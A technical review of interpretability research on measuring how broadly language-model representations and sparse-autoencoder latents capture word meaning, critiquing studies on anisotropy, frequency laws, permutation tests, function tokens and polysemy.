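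Ethayarajh corrected for this by subtracting the similarity of random words, which leaves 0.05 here. The subtraction preserves the ranking of words within a layer, but the differences between them shrink as this baseline rises. In GPT-2's last layer, the baseline is so close to 1 that no word can score much above 0. Ethayarajh concluded that the vectors in that layer are almost as context-specific as possible, but the correction would produce a similar result for nearly any set of words.

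Subtracting the average state from every vector removes the shared part and would restore the 0.5. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) takes this approach and also reports that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was about 60 times as anisotropic as the next of six large models, so raw values of $v$ from different models are not comparable. Sometimes the anisotropy comes from a few oversized dimensions that dominate the cosine. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) describes earlier work that fixed this by putting all dimensions on the same scale.

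However, anisotropy may be more than noise. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) links it to the way attention learns to focus sharply on a few tokens. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) discuss evidence that it partly reflects syntax and word frequency. They found that, late in training, the static embeddings of frequent tokens moved less than those of rare tokens in two families of decoder-only models. Frequency can therefore affect the geometry for reasons unrelated to meaning, which could confound any study that compares breadth with frequency.

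### Frequent words have broader uses

In 1945, the linguist George Zipf proposed that a word's number of meanings $m$ grows with its frequency $f$ as $m \propto f^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ around 0.5, so a word 100 times as frequent should have ten times as many meanings. According to *Polysemy and brevity versus frequency in language* (2019), Zipf derived this formula from other laws and never tested it. Later researchers counted meanings in dictionaries, but dictionaries differ in how finely they divide senses. A dictionary count is also the same whether a word's senses occur equally often or one sense accounts for 99% of its uses.

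Nagata and Tanaka-Ishii replaced the number of meanings with $v$ and fitted

$$\log v = \alpha \log f + c$$

Their main corpora were the British National Corpus, a collection of American texts from the 2000s, and two Japanese collections, each with roughly 70 to 200 million tokens or characters. They took vectors from the final layer of large English and Japanese BERT models. From the 20,000 most frequent words, they kept those with more than 100 occurrences, and averaged frequency and breadth over groups of 100 words with neighbouring frequency ranks.

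Breadth rose with frequency in all four corpora and in 27 Bible corpora covering 24 languages, where the average slope was 0.043 and the average $R^2$ was 0.85. But the effect is small. The slope for the American texts was 0.056, so a thousandfold increase in frequency goes with an increase in $v$ of only 47%. The averaging also hides differences between individual words, so frequency may predict the breadth of any one word poorly even when the fit is good.

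Even vectors with no meaning can produce a positive slope. Replacing every occurrence with a random vector gave an almost perfect fit, with a slope of 0.5. The mean of $f$ random vectors has a length of about $1/\sqrt{f}$, so $v$ grows with $\sqrt{f}$ just because there are more vectors to average. This effect can explain very little of the result for real words, whose vectors share a direction. If a word's true $\ell$ is 0.7 and its occurrences are independent, going from 100 occurrences to infinitely many raises $v$ by only about 1.5%.

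Word frequencies alone don't produce the law either. When the team shuffled the words of the American corpus, breadth fell with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then rose. The law also disappeared in smaller models. The last column of the table gives the correlation between $v$ and the number of senses each word has in WordNet, a database of English word senses.

| BERT model | Parameters (millions) | Slope | Correlation with WordNet |
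|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 340 | 0.056 | 0.42 |
| Base | 110 | 0.060 | 0.47 |
| Medium | 41.7 | −0.00006 | 0.31 |
| Small | 29.1 | −0.008 | 0.25 |
| Mini | 11.3 | −0.030 | 0.12 |
| Tiny | 4.4 | −0.037 | −0.05 |

Nagata and Tanaka-Ishii suspect that small models represent rare words poorly and give them very different vectors in contexts that differ only superficially. The medium model did follow the law for words with more than 1,000 occurrences. Errors in the text can also inflate a word's measured breadth. Learners of English sometimes write "form" for "from", which adds the preposition's uses to the noun and verb uses of "form".

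GPT-2 needed far more parameters than BERT to show the law. The 345-million-parameter version had a negative slope, but the law appeared in the version with 1.6 billion, about 14 times as many as BERT-base. Nagata and Tanaka-Ishii attribute this to the fact that GPT-2 uses only the text before a word. The choice of layer may also matter, because GPT-2's final layer mostly represents the next token and is the most anisotropic. A middle layer might show the law in a smaller model.

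Wang, Yao and Ren (2026), in *Does AI-Encoded Meaning Align with Human Meaning?*, extended the comparison to newer models from the Qwen3 family, with up to 8 billion parameters. They measured breadth by the same $v$, by the average variance of each dimension, and by the number of clusters that an algorithm found. The last two fitted the law better than $v$. All three tended to rise less steeply with frequency than counts of dictionary senses, whose slopes ranged from 0.173 to 0.343, and larger models came no closer to those slopes.

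Wang, Yao and Ren conclude that models underestimate how many meanings frequent words have. This doesn't follow from the results for $v$ and the variance, because neither is a count of meanings. A word with twice as many senses need not have twice the spread, so a flatter slope could reflect a different scale. The cluster count is a fairer comparison, though it depends on where the algorithm draws boundaries.

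### Testing whether one word is broader than another

A dictionary editor deciding which entries need more senses has to compare individual words, and a small difference in $v$ might just be chance. Ehara (2026), in *Accurate and Efficient Statistical Testing for Word Semantic Breadth*, adapts a standard permutation test to this problem. The test calculates the difference between $\log v$ for the two words, then pools their vectors and splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes. It repeats the split thousands of times. If $B$ is the number of splits, $T$ is the real difference and $T_b$ is the difference after split $b$, then

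$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B+1}$$

A small $p$ means that random splits rarely produce such a large difference. But the two clouds usually point in different directions because the words have different meanings. Each random group then mixes two directions and is wider than either original cloud. Ehara argues that the test therefore detects differences in breadth that don't exist.

The difference between the two random groups can mislead even though both become wider, probably because of the logarithm. The same small change in $\ell$ alters $\log v$ about 2.5 times as much when $\ell$ is 0.9 as when it is 0.7. Differences between wide random groups could therefore be too small, which would make the real difference look exceptional.

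Ehara's solution is to reflect one cloud in a mirror so that both have the same mean direction. If $\hat\mu_X$ and $\hat\mu_Y$ are the two mean directions, each vector $x$ of the first word becomes

$$x' = x - 2u\,(u \cdot x), \qquad u = \frac{\hat\mu_X - \hat\mu_Y}{\lVert \hat\mu_X - \hat\mu_Y \rVert}$$

This is called a Householder reflection. In two dimensions, if one cloud points east and the other north, the reflection swaps each vector's two coordinates, so $(0.8, 0.6)$ becomes $(0.6, 0.8)$. The distances within the cloud stay the same, and so does $v$. The random splits come after the reflection.

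The main experiment used the British National Corpus and ModernBERT, a recent model of the same type as BERT. Ehara ranked words by $v$ and drew 300 pairs at each gap from 1 to 10 ranks. Words ranked this closely should have nearly the same breadth, so every difference significant at the 1% level counted as a false positive. The table gives the number of pairs that differed significantly under each test, and how many of those pairs had different numbers of senses in WordNet.

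| Gap in rank | Pairs | Standard test | With reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 2,700 | 42 (20 with different sense counts) | 43 (21) |
| 10 | 300 | 12 (5) | 8 (5) |

At a gap of 10, the false-positive rate fell from 4.0% to 2.67%. Ehara reports this as a 32.5% reduction in error, but it is a difference of four pairs, and there was no overall improvement at the smaller gaps. The two ways of scoring also conflict on the eight pairs that the new test called different at a gap of 10. All eight count as errors by rank, but five count as successes by WordNet.

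A second experiment used a 5% significance level and 500 pairs for each setting. Ehara treated words 50 ranks apart as equally broad and words 100 ranks apart as different in breadth. For each test, the table gives the share of pairs classified as different, first without the reflection and then with it.

| Corpus and model | 50 ranks apart | 100 ranks apart |
|---|---|---|
| British National Corpus, BERT-tiny | 3.4% → 2.4% | 6.4% → 4.4% |
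| British National Corpus, ModernBERT | 4.0% → 2.2% | 9.0% → 6.2% |
| Japanese corpus, BERT-large | 3.2% → 2.2% | 9.0% → 4.6% |

The reflection made the test more cautious in every case, but the standard test already rejected fewer than 5% of pairs at a gap of 50 ranks. At a gap of 100, the test with the reflection found few of the supposed differences. Rejecting 5% of pairs at random would have found more of them in two of the three settings. It is also unclear why a gap of 50 should count as no difference and a gap of 100 as a real one.

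Ehara also split the occurrences of each of 20 words at random, which guarantees that the two halves have equal breadth. The two tests gave almost identical results, as expected, because both halves already point in the same direction. Rotating one half before testing would give two clouds with equal breadth but different directions, which is the case the reflection is meant to handle.

The individual words show how loosely breadth tracks dictionary senses.

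| Word | $v$ | Senses in WordNet |
|---|---|---|
| triple | 0.000813 | 7 |
| articulate | 0.000740 | 7 |
| mark | 0.000718 | 30 |
| debtor | 0.000123 | 1 |
| colitis | 0.000103 | 1 |

In the Japanese data, the differences between *shomotsu* ("books") and *kikan* ("trachea") and between *kaden* ("home appliances") and *souon* ("noise") were no longer significant after the reflection, but the difference between *bukkyo* ("Buddhism") and *kanryou* ("bureaucrats") still was. No independent measure of breadth shows which of these results are right.

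The test runs quickly because a graphics processor can calculate many random splits in one matrix multiplication, using $+1$ for vectors in the first group and $-1$ for the rest. This cut the time for 20,000 splits from 31.8 seconds to 1.4. Extracting the vectors took around four hours for each corpus.

### Semantic volume

Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, proposes a measure of breadth that needs no corpus. It assumes that the model's final states lie on a smooth curved surface, or manifold, $\mathcal{M}$. Each token $t$ has a region containing the states that give it the highest logit $u_t$, and the token's semantic volume is the size of this region:

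$$R_t = \{h \in \mathcal{M} : u_t(h) \ge u_w(h) \text{ for every token } w\}, \qquad \mu(R_t) = \int_{R_t} d\,\mathrm{vol}$$

Mabrok describes semantic volume as a token's "conceptual breadth" and expects words with several meanings to have large regions. But by its definition, semantic volume measures the states in which a token is the most likely next one, not the states that follow the token. The state after "Once upon a" belongs to the region of "time". After the model reads "time", its state belongs to the region of whichever token is most likely next.

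Semantic volume is therefore closer to usage breadth than to continuation breadth, but it can differ from both. A token that is never the model's first choice has a volume of zero, however many meanings it has. The volume also depends on a distance called the Fisher metric, under which two states are close if they give similar predictions. This distance is almost zero when the model is nearly certain of the next token, so a word that the model predicts confidently in hundreds of different contexts may still have a small volume.

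Mabrok proves two main theorems. One gives a lower bound on how accurately a finite vocabulary can represent the states on the manifold. The other is that, for small $\varepsilon$, the share of the manifold where the top two logits differ by less than $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\varepsilon$. Neither theorem is about the volume of an individual token, and both assume that the manifold is smooth and compact, which is a hypothesis about language models.

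The measurements come from six GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. By one of the two estimates, the states varied in at most about 20 independent directions, though the vectors had 768 to 2,048 dimensions. Mabrok also measured curvature and the gap between the top two logits. The share of gaps smaller than $\varepsilon$ grew roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon$, as predicted, but this is weak support for the theory. Almost any smooth spread of gaps would give the same pattern near zero, and the experiment counted positions in text, whereas the theorem concerns volume. Mabrok did not measure the semantic volume of any token, so the connection between semantic volume and multiple meanings is untested.

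### Varied uses with narrow continuations, and the reverse

Suppose a corpus contains "day" in only four well-known lines: "Give us this day our daily bread", "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?", "An apple a day keeps the doctor away" and "On the first day of Christmas". A model that has memorised them can predict how each one continues. But a prayer, a sonnet, a proverb and a carol are very different contexts, so we also assume that the model's four states at "day" are at right angles.

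Now imagine "Comments" occurs only at the end of one standard feedback form. The text before it is the same every time apart from a name and a date, but people can write anything after it. Suppose 1,000 comments are equally likely. With invented values of $\ell$ and 1,024 dimensions, the two words compare as follows.

| Word | $\ell$ | $v$ | Entropy after each occurrence | Entropy of all continuations pooled |
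|---|---|---|---|---|
| "day" | 0.5 | 0.0015 | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| "Comments" | 0.99 | 0.00002 | 10 bits | 10 bits |

"Day" has about 75 times the usage breadth of "Comments", but no continuation breadth. The last column shows how easily the two measures can be confused. Pooling everything that follows "day" in the corpus would give four equally common continuations, or 2 bits of entropy, even though the model predicts the continuation with certainty in each context.

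The two kinds of breadth would differ even if the state at a word recorded only the model's prediction. The spread of the states would then measure how much the predictions vary between occurrences. The states would be far apart if the model confidently predicted a different continuation at each of four occurrences, but identical if it made the same uncertain prediction a thousand times.

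## Measuring breadth in active features

Measuring the spread of a word's states treats each state as a single point. An SAE breaks each state into latents, which allows several other measurements. The first is the number of latents active at a single occurrence of "bank", which is the L0 at that token. The second is the number of different latents that "bank" activates across a corpus, which is a form of usage breadth. The third is the range of text that activates a given latent. For example, a full stop might activate 100 latents each time it occurs but half of the SAE's latents over a whole corpus. A latent for the name "Robert" is active on very little text, regardless of how many other latents are active at the same time.

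### Counting the latents at one token

A top-k SAE activates the same number of latents on every token, and in other designs the developers still choose the average number, or L0, when they set the sparsity. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that there is a correct L0. If the L0 is too low, the SAE merges features that tend to occur together, and if it is too high, the SAE mixes features in other ways. They found that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low. Changing the L0 therefore changes both how many latents are active at "bank" and what those latents represent.

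*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an SAE that adds about 20 activations at each token and rebuilds the state from these and activations carried over from earlier tokens. A researcher could count as active only the new activations or all those the decoder uses.

A raw count also treats a faint latent the same as a strong one. Weighting by activation gives an effective count, which is the inverse Simpson index applied to each latent's share of the total:

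$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i f_i\right)^2}{\sum_i f_i^2}$$

If three latents have strengths of 8, 1 and 1, the effective count is $10^2/66$, or about 1.5. Adding ten latents with strengths of 0.1 would raise the raw count from 3 to 13 but the effective count only to 1.8. Computing the effective count as the perplexity of the shares instead gives 1.9 for the original three latents, so researchers need to state which formula they used.

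In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) gave the smallest GPT-2 random ten-token texts and examined the state at the last token, near the start of the network. Among states that the SAE reconstructed well, about 21 latents were active on average, and the number varied little. The strongest latent had about 49% of the total latent norm and the second about 10%. A state with these shares has an effective count between 3.4 and 3.9, depending on how the other 19 latents divide the rest. The figures may be quite different in later layers, where the model has had more chance to combine information from the context.

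The effective count also assumes that the latents are unrelated. In the same GPT-2 data, pairs of active latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.29, so their directions partly overlap. The eigenvalue entropy that researchers use when answers are similar could correct for this overlap.

In their main experiment, Giglemiani and colleagues pushed a real state towards various targets in 100 small steps and recorded when the model's final layer changed most sharply. On average, this happened at step 41 when the target was another real state and at step 52 when it was a random point. They then built artificial targets that kept a real state's latent strengths but swapped each latent for another that fires about as often. The change came at step 50, almost as late as for random points. When the new latents' angles to the strongest one also roughly matched the original angles, it came at step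 43. Two states can therefore have the same raw and effective counts but affect the model very differently, depending on how their latents relate to each other.

Giving strong latents the most weight has a further problem. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tested whether individual latents respond to a single concept, and the most dominant quarter of each dictionary did worse than the rest, averaging 61.8% compared with 64.1%. The gap is small, but it means that an effective count of 1.5 doesn't necessarily correspond to one and a half concepts.

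### The features that function words activate

The states of function words are among the most varied. In *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens*, Zhang, Lin and Li (2025) found that these words also activate a large share of SAE latents, and they built a theory of memory on this finding.

They define function tokens as the most common tokens in a large training corpus, added in order of frequency until the set covers 40% of all occurrences. This took 122 tokens. Most are punctuation marks, articles, prepositions and the like, but the list also includes digits, "time", "people" and "said". Every other token counts as a content token.

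Zhang and colleagues ran Gemma 2 9B on 10,000 documents, about 5 million tokens, and applied SAEs with 1,048,576 latents to three of its layers. They linked a token to a latent if the token activated the latent at least once. The table shows the share of latents linked to at least one of the most frequent tokens, as tokens are added one at a time.

| Tokens included | Layer 9 | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
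|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 23% | 51% | 37% |
| and comma | 32% | 62% | 50% |
| and "the" | 37% | 67% | 55% |
| and line break | 40% | 71% | 60% |
| and "and" | 41% | 72% | 61% |
| Ten most frequent tokens | 49% | 76% | 68% |

These numbers are hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues didn't control for how often each token occurs. If 100 latents are active at every position, a word that occurs five times can activate at most 500 different latents, whatever it means. The full stop occurs about 100,000 times in a sample of this size, so it could activate many more. The ten tokens together make up roughly a fifth of the text, and a random fifth of the content tokens might also activate most of the dictionary. A fair comparison would use the same number of occurrences of each token.

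Frequency may not explain everything, though. The line break and "and" are adjacent in the frequency ranking, but in layer 20 the line break adds 4.4 percentage points and "and" adds only 0.7. The line break comes before "and", so it has more latents left to add, but not nearly enough to explain the difference. A model may use the end of a line to gather information about the text so far.

The second part of the theory is that context determines which latents a function token activates. Zhang and colleagues asked the chat version of the model to name the capital of Russia in Chinese. A "speak Chinese" latent became active at "Chinese" and a "Russia" latent at "Russia". Both were active again at later function tokens, including the line break at the end of the prompt. When the question was about the UK, the same tokens activated a "UK" latent instead.

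They then added these latents' directions to the state at the final line break of other prompts. The model normally answered "Japan" when asked where Mount Fuji is. It gave the Chinese word for Japan with the "speak Chinese" latent added, "Russia" with the "Russia" latent, and the Chinese word for the UK with both "speak Chinese" and "UK". When the model had to name a university, adding the "Russia" latent made it answer "Moscow State University", so this latent does more than make the word "Russia" likely.

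The experiment shows that the state at a line break can control the answer, but it doesn't show that function tokens are special. The chat format puts a line break just before the answer, and the model has to predict the first word of the answer from whatever token is there. Zhang and colleagues also selected the latents for their ability to produce these effects at that position. Repeating the experiment with prompts that end in a content word would separate the role of the token from the role of its position.

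The researchers trained two models from scratch on 627 billion tokens and grouped the prediction loss by the types of the current and next tokens. A higher loss means a worse prediction.

| Current token → next token | 1.5 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Function → content | 4.88 | 4.27 |
| Content → content | 3.69 | 3.08 |
| Function → function | 2.12 | 1.87 |
| Content → function | 1.90 | 1.64 |

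Both models learned to predict function tokens first. After 3,000 training steps, the model in one example predicted only words such as "the" and "a". Content tokens that follow function tokens stayed the hardest to predict, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that predicting them drives the model to learn new features. But content tokens include pieces of words, and the second half of a long word is often easy to guess from the first. That alone could make the loss lower after content tokens.

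The number of features grew during training in SAEs trained at three checkpoints of the smaller model. However, Zhang and colleagues lowered the sparsity penalty from 10 to 4 to 2.5 across the checkpoints to keep reconstruction quality about the same. A lower penalty lets more latents be active, so the growth partly reflects the settings. The result more directly shows that later states need more latents for the same reconstruction quality.

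This evidence doesn't establish that predicting words after function tokens *causes* the growth. A direct test would change the training text. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) does this for a different purpose, using versions of English with no function words, with only five, or with function words moved away from phrase edges. Counting features in models trained on such texts would show whether function words affect feature growth, and whether their frequency or position is responsible.

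Zhang and colleagues describe the activation of latents at function tokens as memory retrieval. In their example, though, "Russia" and the instruction to use Chinese are both in the prompt, and attention can carry them to the line break. The model does have to retrieve from memory that the capital is Moscow, but the experiment doesn't trace where that fact comes from. The data support the more modest conclusion that function tokens often carry information from earlier in the text that helps predict what comes next.

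### How much text one latent covers

The simplest measure of a latent's breadth is the share of tokens at which it is active. Breadth depends on the size of the dictionary. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) fed a model each token in its vocabulary separately and found that fewer of these tokens activated each latent in larger SAEs.

At the narrow extreme are latents for a single word. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, searched for them among 3.9 million latents from six models. They looked at the 20 tokens that activated each latent most strongly. To qualify, a latent had to pass three tests:

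- The highest activation $v_1$ had to exceed the second highest $v_2$ by at least 30%, measured as $(v_1-v_2)/v_1$.
- One word, in any capitalisation, had to fill at least 60% of the 20 places.
- The token had to begin a word, which excludes fragments from the middle of words.

The first test is odd because a latent that responds equally strongly to every "Paris" would fail it. Only 364 of the 294,912 latents for the smallest GPT-2 qualified, and 91% of these were in the first layer, where the state is still mainly a record of the current token. Of the qualifying latents, 64% had automatically generated labels that contained the word itself, compared with 8% of other latents.

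About half of the single-token latents across the six models were for ordinary nouns, and only 4.6% were for function words. Although 4.6% is a large share for so few words, it is small compared with how often they appear in text. "The" can therefore have its own latent and still activate thousands of others across a corpus.

Cho and colleagues then removed single-token latents from the state. In 178 of 208 layers, this lowered the model's score for the word significantly more than removing comparable latents did. The score is for the same word coming next, such as a second "bank" after "bank", so the result doesn't show how much the latent affects more natural continuations such as "to deposit".

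The results also depended on the SAE. Single-token latents seemed 46 times as common in a set of SAEs for Gemma 2 9B as in a set for Llama 3.1 8B, but the full paper explains that a conversion step had altered the Llama latents' activations. A second method, which compares latents' directions with word embeddings, found 2,872 single-token latents in the Llama SAEs. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, an earlier summary of the study, attributes the gap to different training objectives. After a removal, the word's rank stayed within twice its old value for 96% to 98% of latents in SAEs from the Llama set, but for 62% to 71% in those for the two Gemma 2 models. The underlying models differ too, so the SAEs may not be the only cause.

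Dense latents are at the other extreme, active on more than 10% of all tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether they are just a by-product of SAE training. They removed the dense latents' directions from Gemma 2 2B's states and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned very few dense latents, whereas removing the same number of ordinary latents had no such effect. Some dense latents track how far the text is into a sentence or paragraph, and others fire on nouns, verbs and other content words, but Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of them.

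Many of these latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions along one line. A few of these pairs seem to change meaning from text to text. In one article, one latent of a pair was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another, the same two latents corresponded to healthcare and a press conference. When Sun and colleagues strengthened one latent of such a pair, the model's continuation often moved towards the topic that had activated the latent in that text. If these latents do take on a new topic in each text, listing all the passages that activate one wouldn't reveal a single broad meaning.

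### How much context a latent depends on

Two latents can share the label "beauty" even though one fires on the word itself and the other on descriptions of beautiful scenes. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) proposes a measure that distinguishes them by how much of the preceding text affects each one.

Let $z$ be a latent's activation at position $T$, and $x_t$ the embedding of the token at an earlier position $t$ or at $T$ itself. The gradient of $z$ with respect to $x_t$ measures how much a small change in that embedding would change the activation. Lin and colleagues square its length, convert the results into shares that add up to one, and take the entropy of the shares:

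$$J_t = \left\lVert \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_t} \right\rVert_2^2, \qquad p_t = \frac{J_t}{\sum_{s \le T} J_s}, \qquad H = -\sum_{t \le T} p_t \log_2 p_t$$

They usually average $H$ over the 32 passages that activate the latent most strongly, with up to 128 tokens of context. If only one token matters, the nonlocality is 0 bits, and if all 128 matter equally, it is 7 bits. In a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a latent for "Robert" was close to 0 bits. A latent for words that introduce relative clauses had a nonlocality of 3.2 bits, equivalent to about 9 equally important tokens, and one for expressions of uncertainty had 5.0 bits, equivalent to 32.

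The ranking of latents was fairly stable across encyclopedia articles, maths problems and Python code, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.92 in Gemma 2 2B. They were lower in Llama 3 8B, averaging 0.40 to 0.61 in the three layers tested. Nonlocality rises through the first half of a network and then levels off. The residual stream as a whole follows much the same curve, so comparisons make most sense within a layer.

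To test whether nonlocality measures abstractness, Lin and colleagues took about 100 latents that fire more often in a model's reasoning than in other text. They inserted the words that most strongly activate each latent into unrelated passages. If the latent still fired, it was probably responding to the words rather than to reasoning. When a latent that didn't fire was randomly paired with one that fired strongly, the one that didn't fire had higher nonlocality 73% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The average nonlocality of the two groups was close, for example 4.71 and 4.19 bits in one layer. In a second test, latents with higher nonlocality tended to keep more of their activation when a language model paraphrased the passage, but the correlation was only 0.27.

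Measuring nonlocality also revealed a misleading set of latents. An earlier study had selected 25 latents that help a model resist harmful requests disguised by surrounding text, but 21 of them had a nonlocality of zero. These 21 fired almost only on the first token of a prompt, where there is no earlier context to depend on, so they were not recognising harmful intent. Yet strengthening just these 21 raised the share of disguised requests that the model resisted from 51% to 91%, while strengthening the other four had no benefit.

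Nonlocality measures how much text a latent depends on, not how much it covers. A latent for "the" covers several percent of English but has a nonlocality near zero. A latent that fires at the end of one particular legal disclaimer could depend on 30 words and cover almost no text beyond that disclaimer.

### Whether feature breadth tracks continuation breadth

A token with many active latents could leave either many or few continuations open. It could leave few if a detailed prefix activates many latents, each of which rules out some continuations.

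The unembedding matrix maps a few directions in the final state to nearly zero, so information stored there has little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Sun and colleagues found that 0.4% of the latents in a late layer of Gemma 2 2B read substantially from these directions, and three-quarters of those were dense. Some of the most direct evidence comes from one opposite pair of these dense latents, whose combined activation was strongly correlated with the entropy of the model's next-token distribution.

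When Sun and colleagues removed the information along this pair's line, the entropy fell. Some latents of this type changed the entropy much more than 50 randomly chosen latents did. The explanation seems to involve a normalisation step that rescales the state before the unembedding. If the model puts a large value in a direction that the unembedding ignores, the normalisation shrinks everything else, including the differences between logits. With only two possible tokens, logits of 2 and 0 give an entropy of 0.53 bits, and halving them to 1 and 0 raises it to 0.84 bits, just as doubling the temperature would. To check this explanation, they held the normalisation factor fixed while removing the pair's information, and the effect on entropy became much smaller.

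This is good evidence that a feature can control continuation breadth, at least in one layer of one model. But the effect comes from the strength of one pair, and the number of active latents need not change. The pair also affects how evenly the model spreads its probability without indicating what the options are.

A different approach is to measure how much of the whole network a prediction needs. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse or Dense?*, treat a model as a graph whose edges are the individual contributions that attention heads and MLPs add at each token. They keep only the largest contributions and compare the resulting next-token distribution with the original. If $\epsilon(s)$ is the error when a fraction $s$ of the edges remains, the computation density is

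$$\rho = \int_0^1 \epsilon(s)\, ds$$

If the error falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as edges return, the density is 0.5. It is lower if a few edges are enough to remove most of the error, and higher if the model needs nearly all of them. Across 13 models and 5,000 short passages from Wikipedia, density correlated positively with the entropy of the prediction in every model, but the correlations were only 0.06 to 0.28. Even at 0.28, entropy accounts for about 8% of the variation in density. Some of the correlation could come from how density is calculated, because flat and peaked distributions may not be equally easy to reproduce with missing edges.

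Word frequency showed a clearer pattern. When the models wrote their own continuations, rarer words took denser computation. In three of the five models, density also fell as the text got longer. Both results fit the idea that harder predictions use more of the network. But a prediction can be hard without being broad, as when a long chain of clues points to one obscure name. The edges are also not SAE latents, so a dense computation could end in a state with only a few active latents.

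*AdaptiveK* (2025) comes closer to linking latents with difficulty. Its SAE estimates how complex a text is and allows more active latents for more complex texts. Because this increase is built into the SAE, it is not evidence about whether the model itself uses more features for those texts.

None of these studies directly compares the effective number of latents with the breadth of the continuations at the same tokens. That comparison would need an SAE whose number of active latents can vary, such as a JumpReLU SAE, and several dictionary sizes to check that the result doesn't depend on one of them. Researchers would also have to sample longer continuations, because grammar affects next-token entropy too strongly for it to be enough on its own. They would need to compare words of similar frequency and the same part of speech at similar positions in a text. Otherwise a correlation could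 just mean that function words differ from nouns in both respects.

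## Experiments that compare active feature sets with word senses and human concepts

If the features active at a word make up its meaning, the word should activate different features when its meaning changes and mostly the same ones when it doesn't. Words that people group together, such as "robin" and "sparrow", should also share more features than words from different groups. Counting active features can't test either prediction, because two sets of 64 features could be identical or share none.

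The usual measure of overlap is Jaccard similarity, the number of latents that two signatures $A$ and $B$ share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

It is 1 for identical signatures and 0 for signatures that share no active latents. Like the signatures, it doesn't depend on how strongly each latent is active.

### Telling the senses of a word apart

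*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tests SAEs on 1,112 pairs of sentences that contain the same word. In half of the pairs the word has the same meaning, as with an open space in the jungle and the space between someone's teeth. In the other half the meaning differs, as with outer space and the space between someone's teeth. The test uses only the strongest latent at the word. An SAE passes if this latent is the same for both sentences when the meaning is the same, and different when the meaning differs.

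SAEs for the fourth layer of the smallest GPT-2 passed 60% of the time with 6,144 latents and 67% with 49,152. Doubling the number of latents from there didn't help. Random guessing would pass 50% of the time. These SAEs had an advantage because their training text came from the same collection of sentences as the test. The table shows the results for three publicly available SAEs.

| Model | Same latent when the meaning is the same | Same latent when the meaning differs | Accuracy |
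|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 62% | 66% |
| Pythia 70M | 72% | 68% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 70% | 52% |

In Gemma, the strongest latent on a word is about as likely to stay the same when the word's meaning changes as when it doesn't. This latent may often just identify the word, as the "grow" latent does on "growing" in *Moby-Dick*. A weaker latent could still distinguish the senses, and Minegishi and colleagues suggest comparing all the latents instead of only the strongest.

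The strongest latent for "space" made tokens such as "shuttle" and "gravity" more likely in the sentence about astronauts, and tokens such as "Layout" and "vacated" more likely in the one about teeth. But for "ball" in the sense of a dance, the top token was "oons", which completes "balloons", so the strongest latent there seems to be about spelling.

ReLU SAEs scored higher on the test than JumpReLU and top-k SAEs, but this ranking is weak evidence. The test uses the F1 score, which combines two rates: how often pairs with the same meaning share their strongest latent, and how often pairs that share it have the same meaning. If an SAE's strongest latent for a word never changed, the rates would be 1 and 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. In the fourth layer, the best JumpReLU SAE scored 0.67 with nearly the same rates, 0.995 and 0.5. The top-k SAEs scored slightly lower, but one of them had a second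 rate of 0.69, so it did respond to changes in meaning. The ReLU SAE scored 0.76, but it was far from sparse, with an average of 531 active latents for a 768-dimensional state.

Different meanings activated different latents more often in later layers than in earlier ones, and more often in attention outputs than in MLP outputs. These results also call for caution, because an SAE that activated latents at random would almost always activate different ones for different meanings.

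Grammar and topic are coarser than word senses, and SAEs seem to do better with them. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured how well a single unit's activation distinguishes labelled classes. Their score is 0 if a unit's activations look the same for every class and 1 if the activations for different classes don't overlap. For 14 classes of encyclopedia text, the average was 0.405 for the individual dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's states, 0.621 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents and 0.680 for one with about 65,000.

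Part of this gain may come from sparsity alone. A unit scores 1 if all its activations come from one class, which can easily happen when a latent rarely fires. Fereidouni and colleagues also listed the 80 latents with the highest average activation for each of four parts of speech. In the smaller SAE, about 18% of the latents on these lists appeared on all four, compared with 38% of the model's own dimensions. Many of the strongest latents therefore don't distinguish between these parts of speech.

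### Latents that are active together in ambiguous uses

A word's use can also fall between two senses. In a project from a 2024 summer research programme, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom searched GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B for groups of latents that tend to activate on the same tokens. One group of five latents in GPT-2 responds mainly to "how". One is most active in questions such as "How did you guys meet?" and another in statements of degree such as "how difficult this issue is". In less clear cases, such as "how I train you", several are active at once. Clarke and colleagues suggest that this mixture may represent the model's uncertainty about the right reading.

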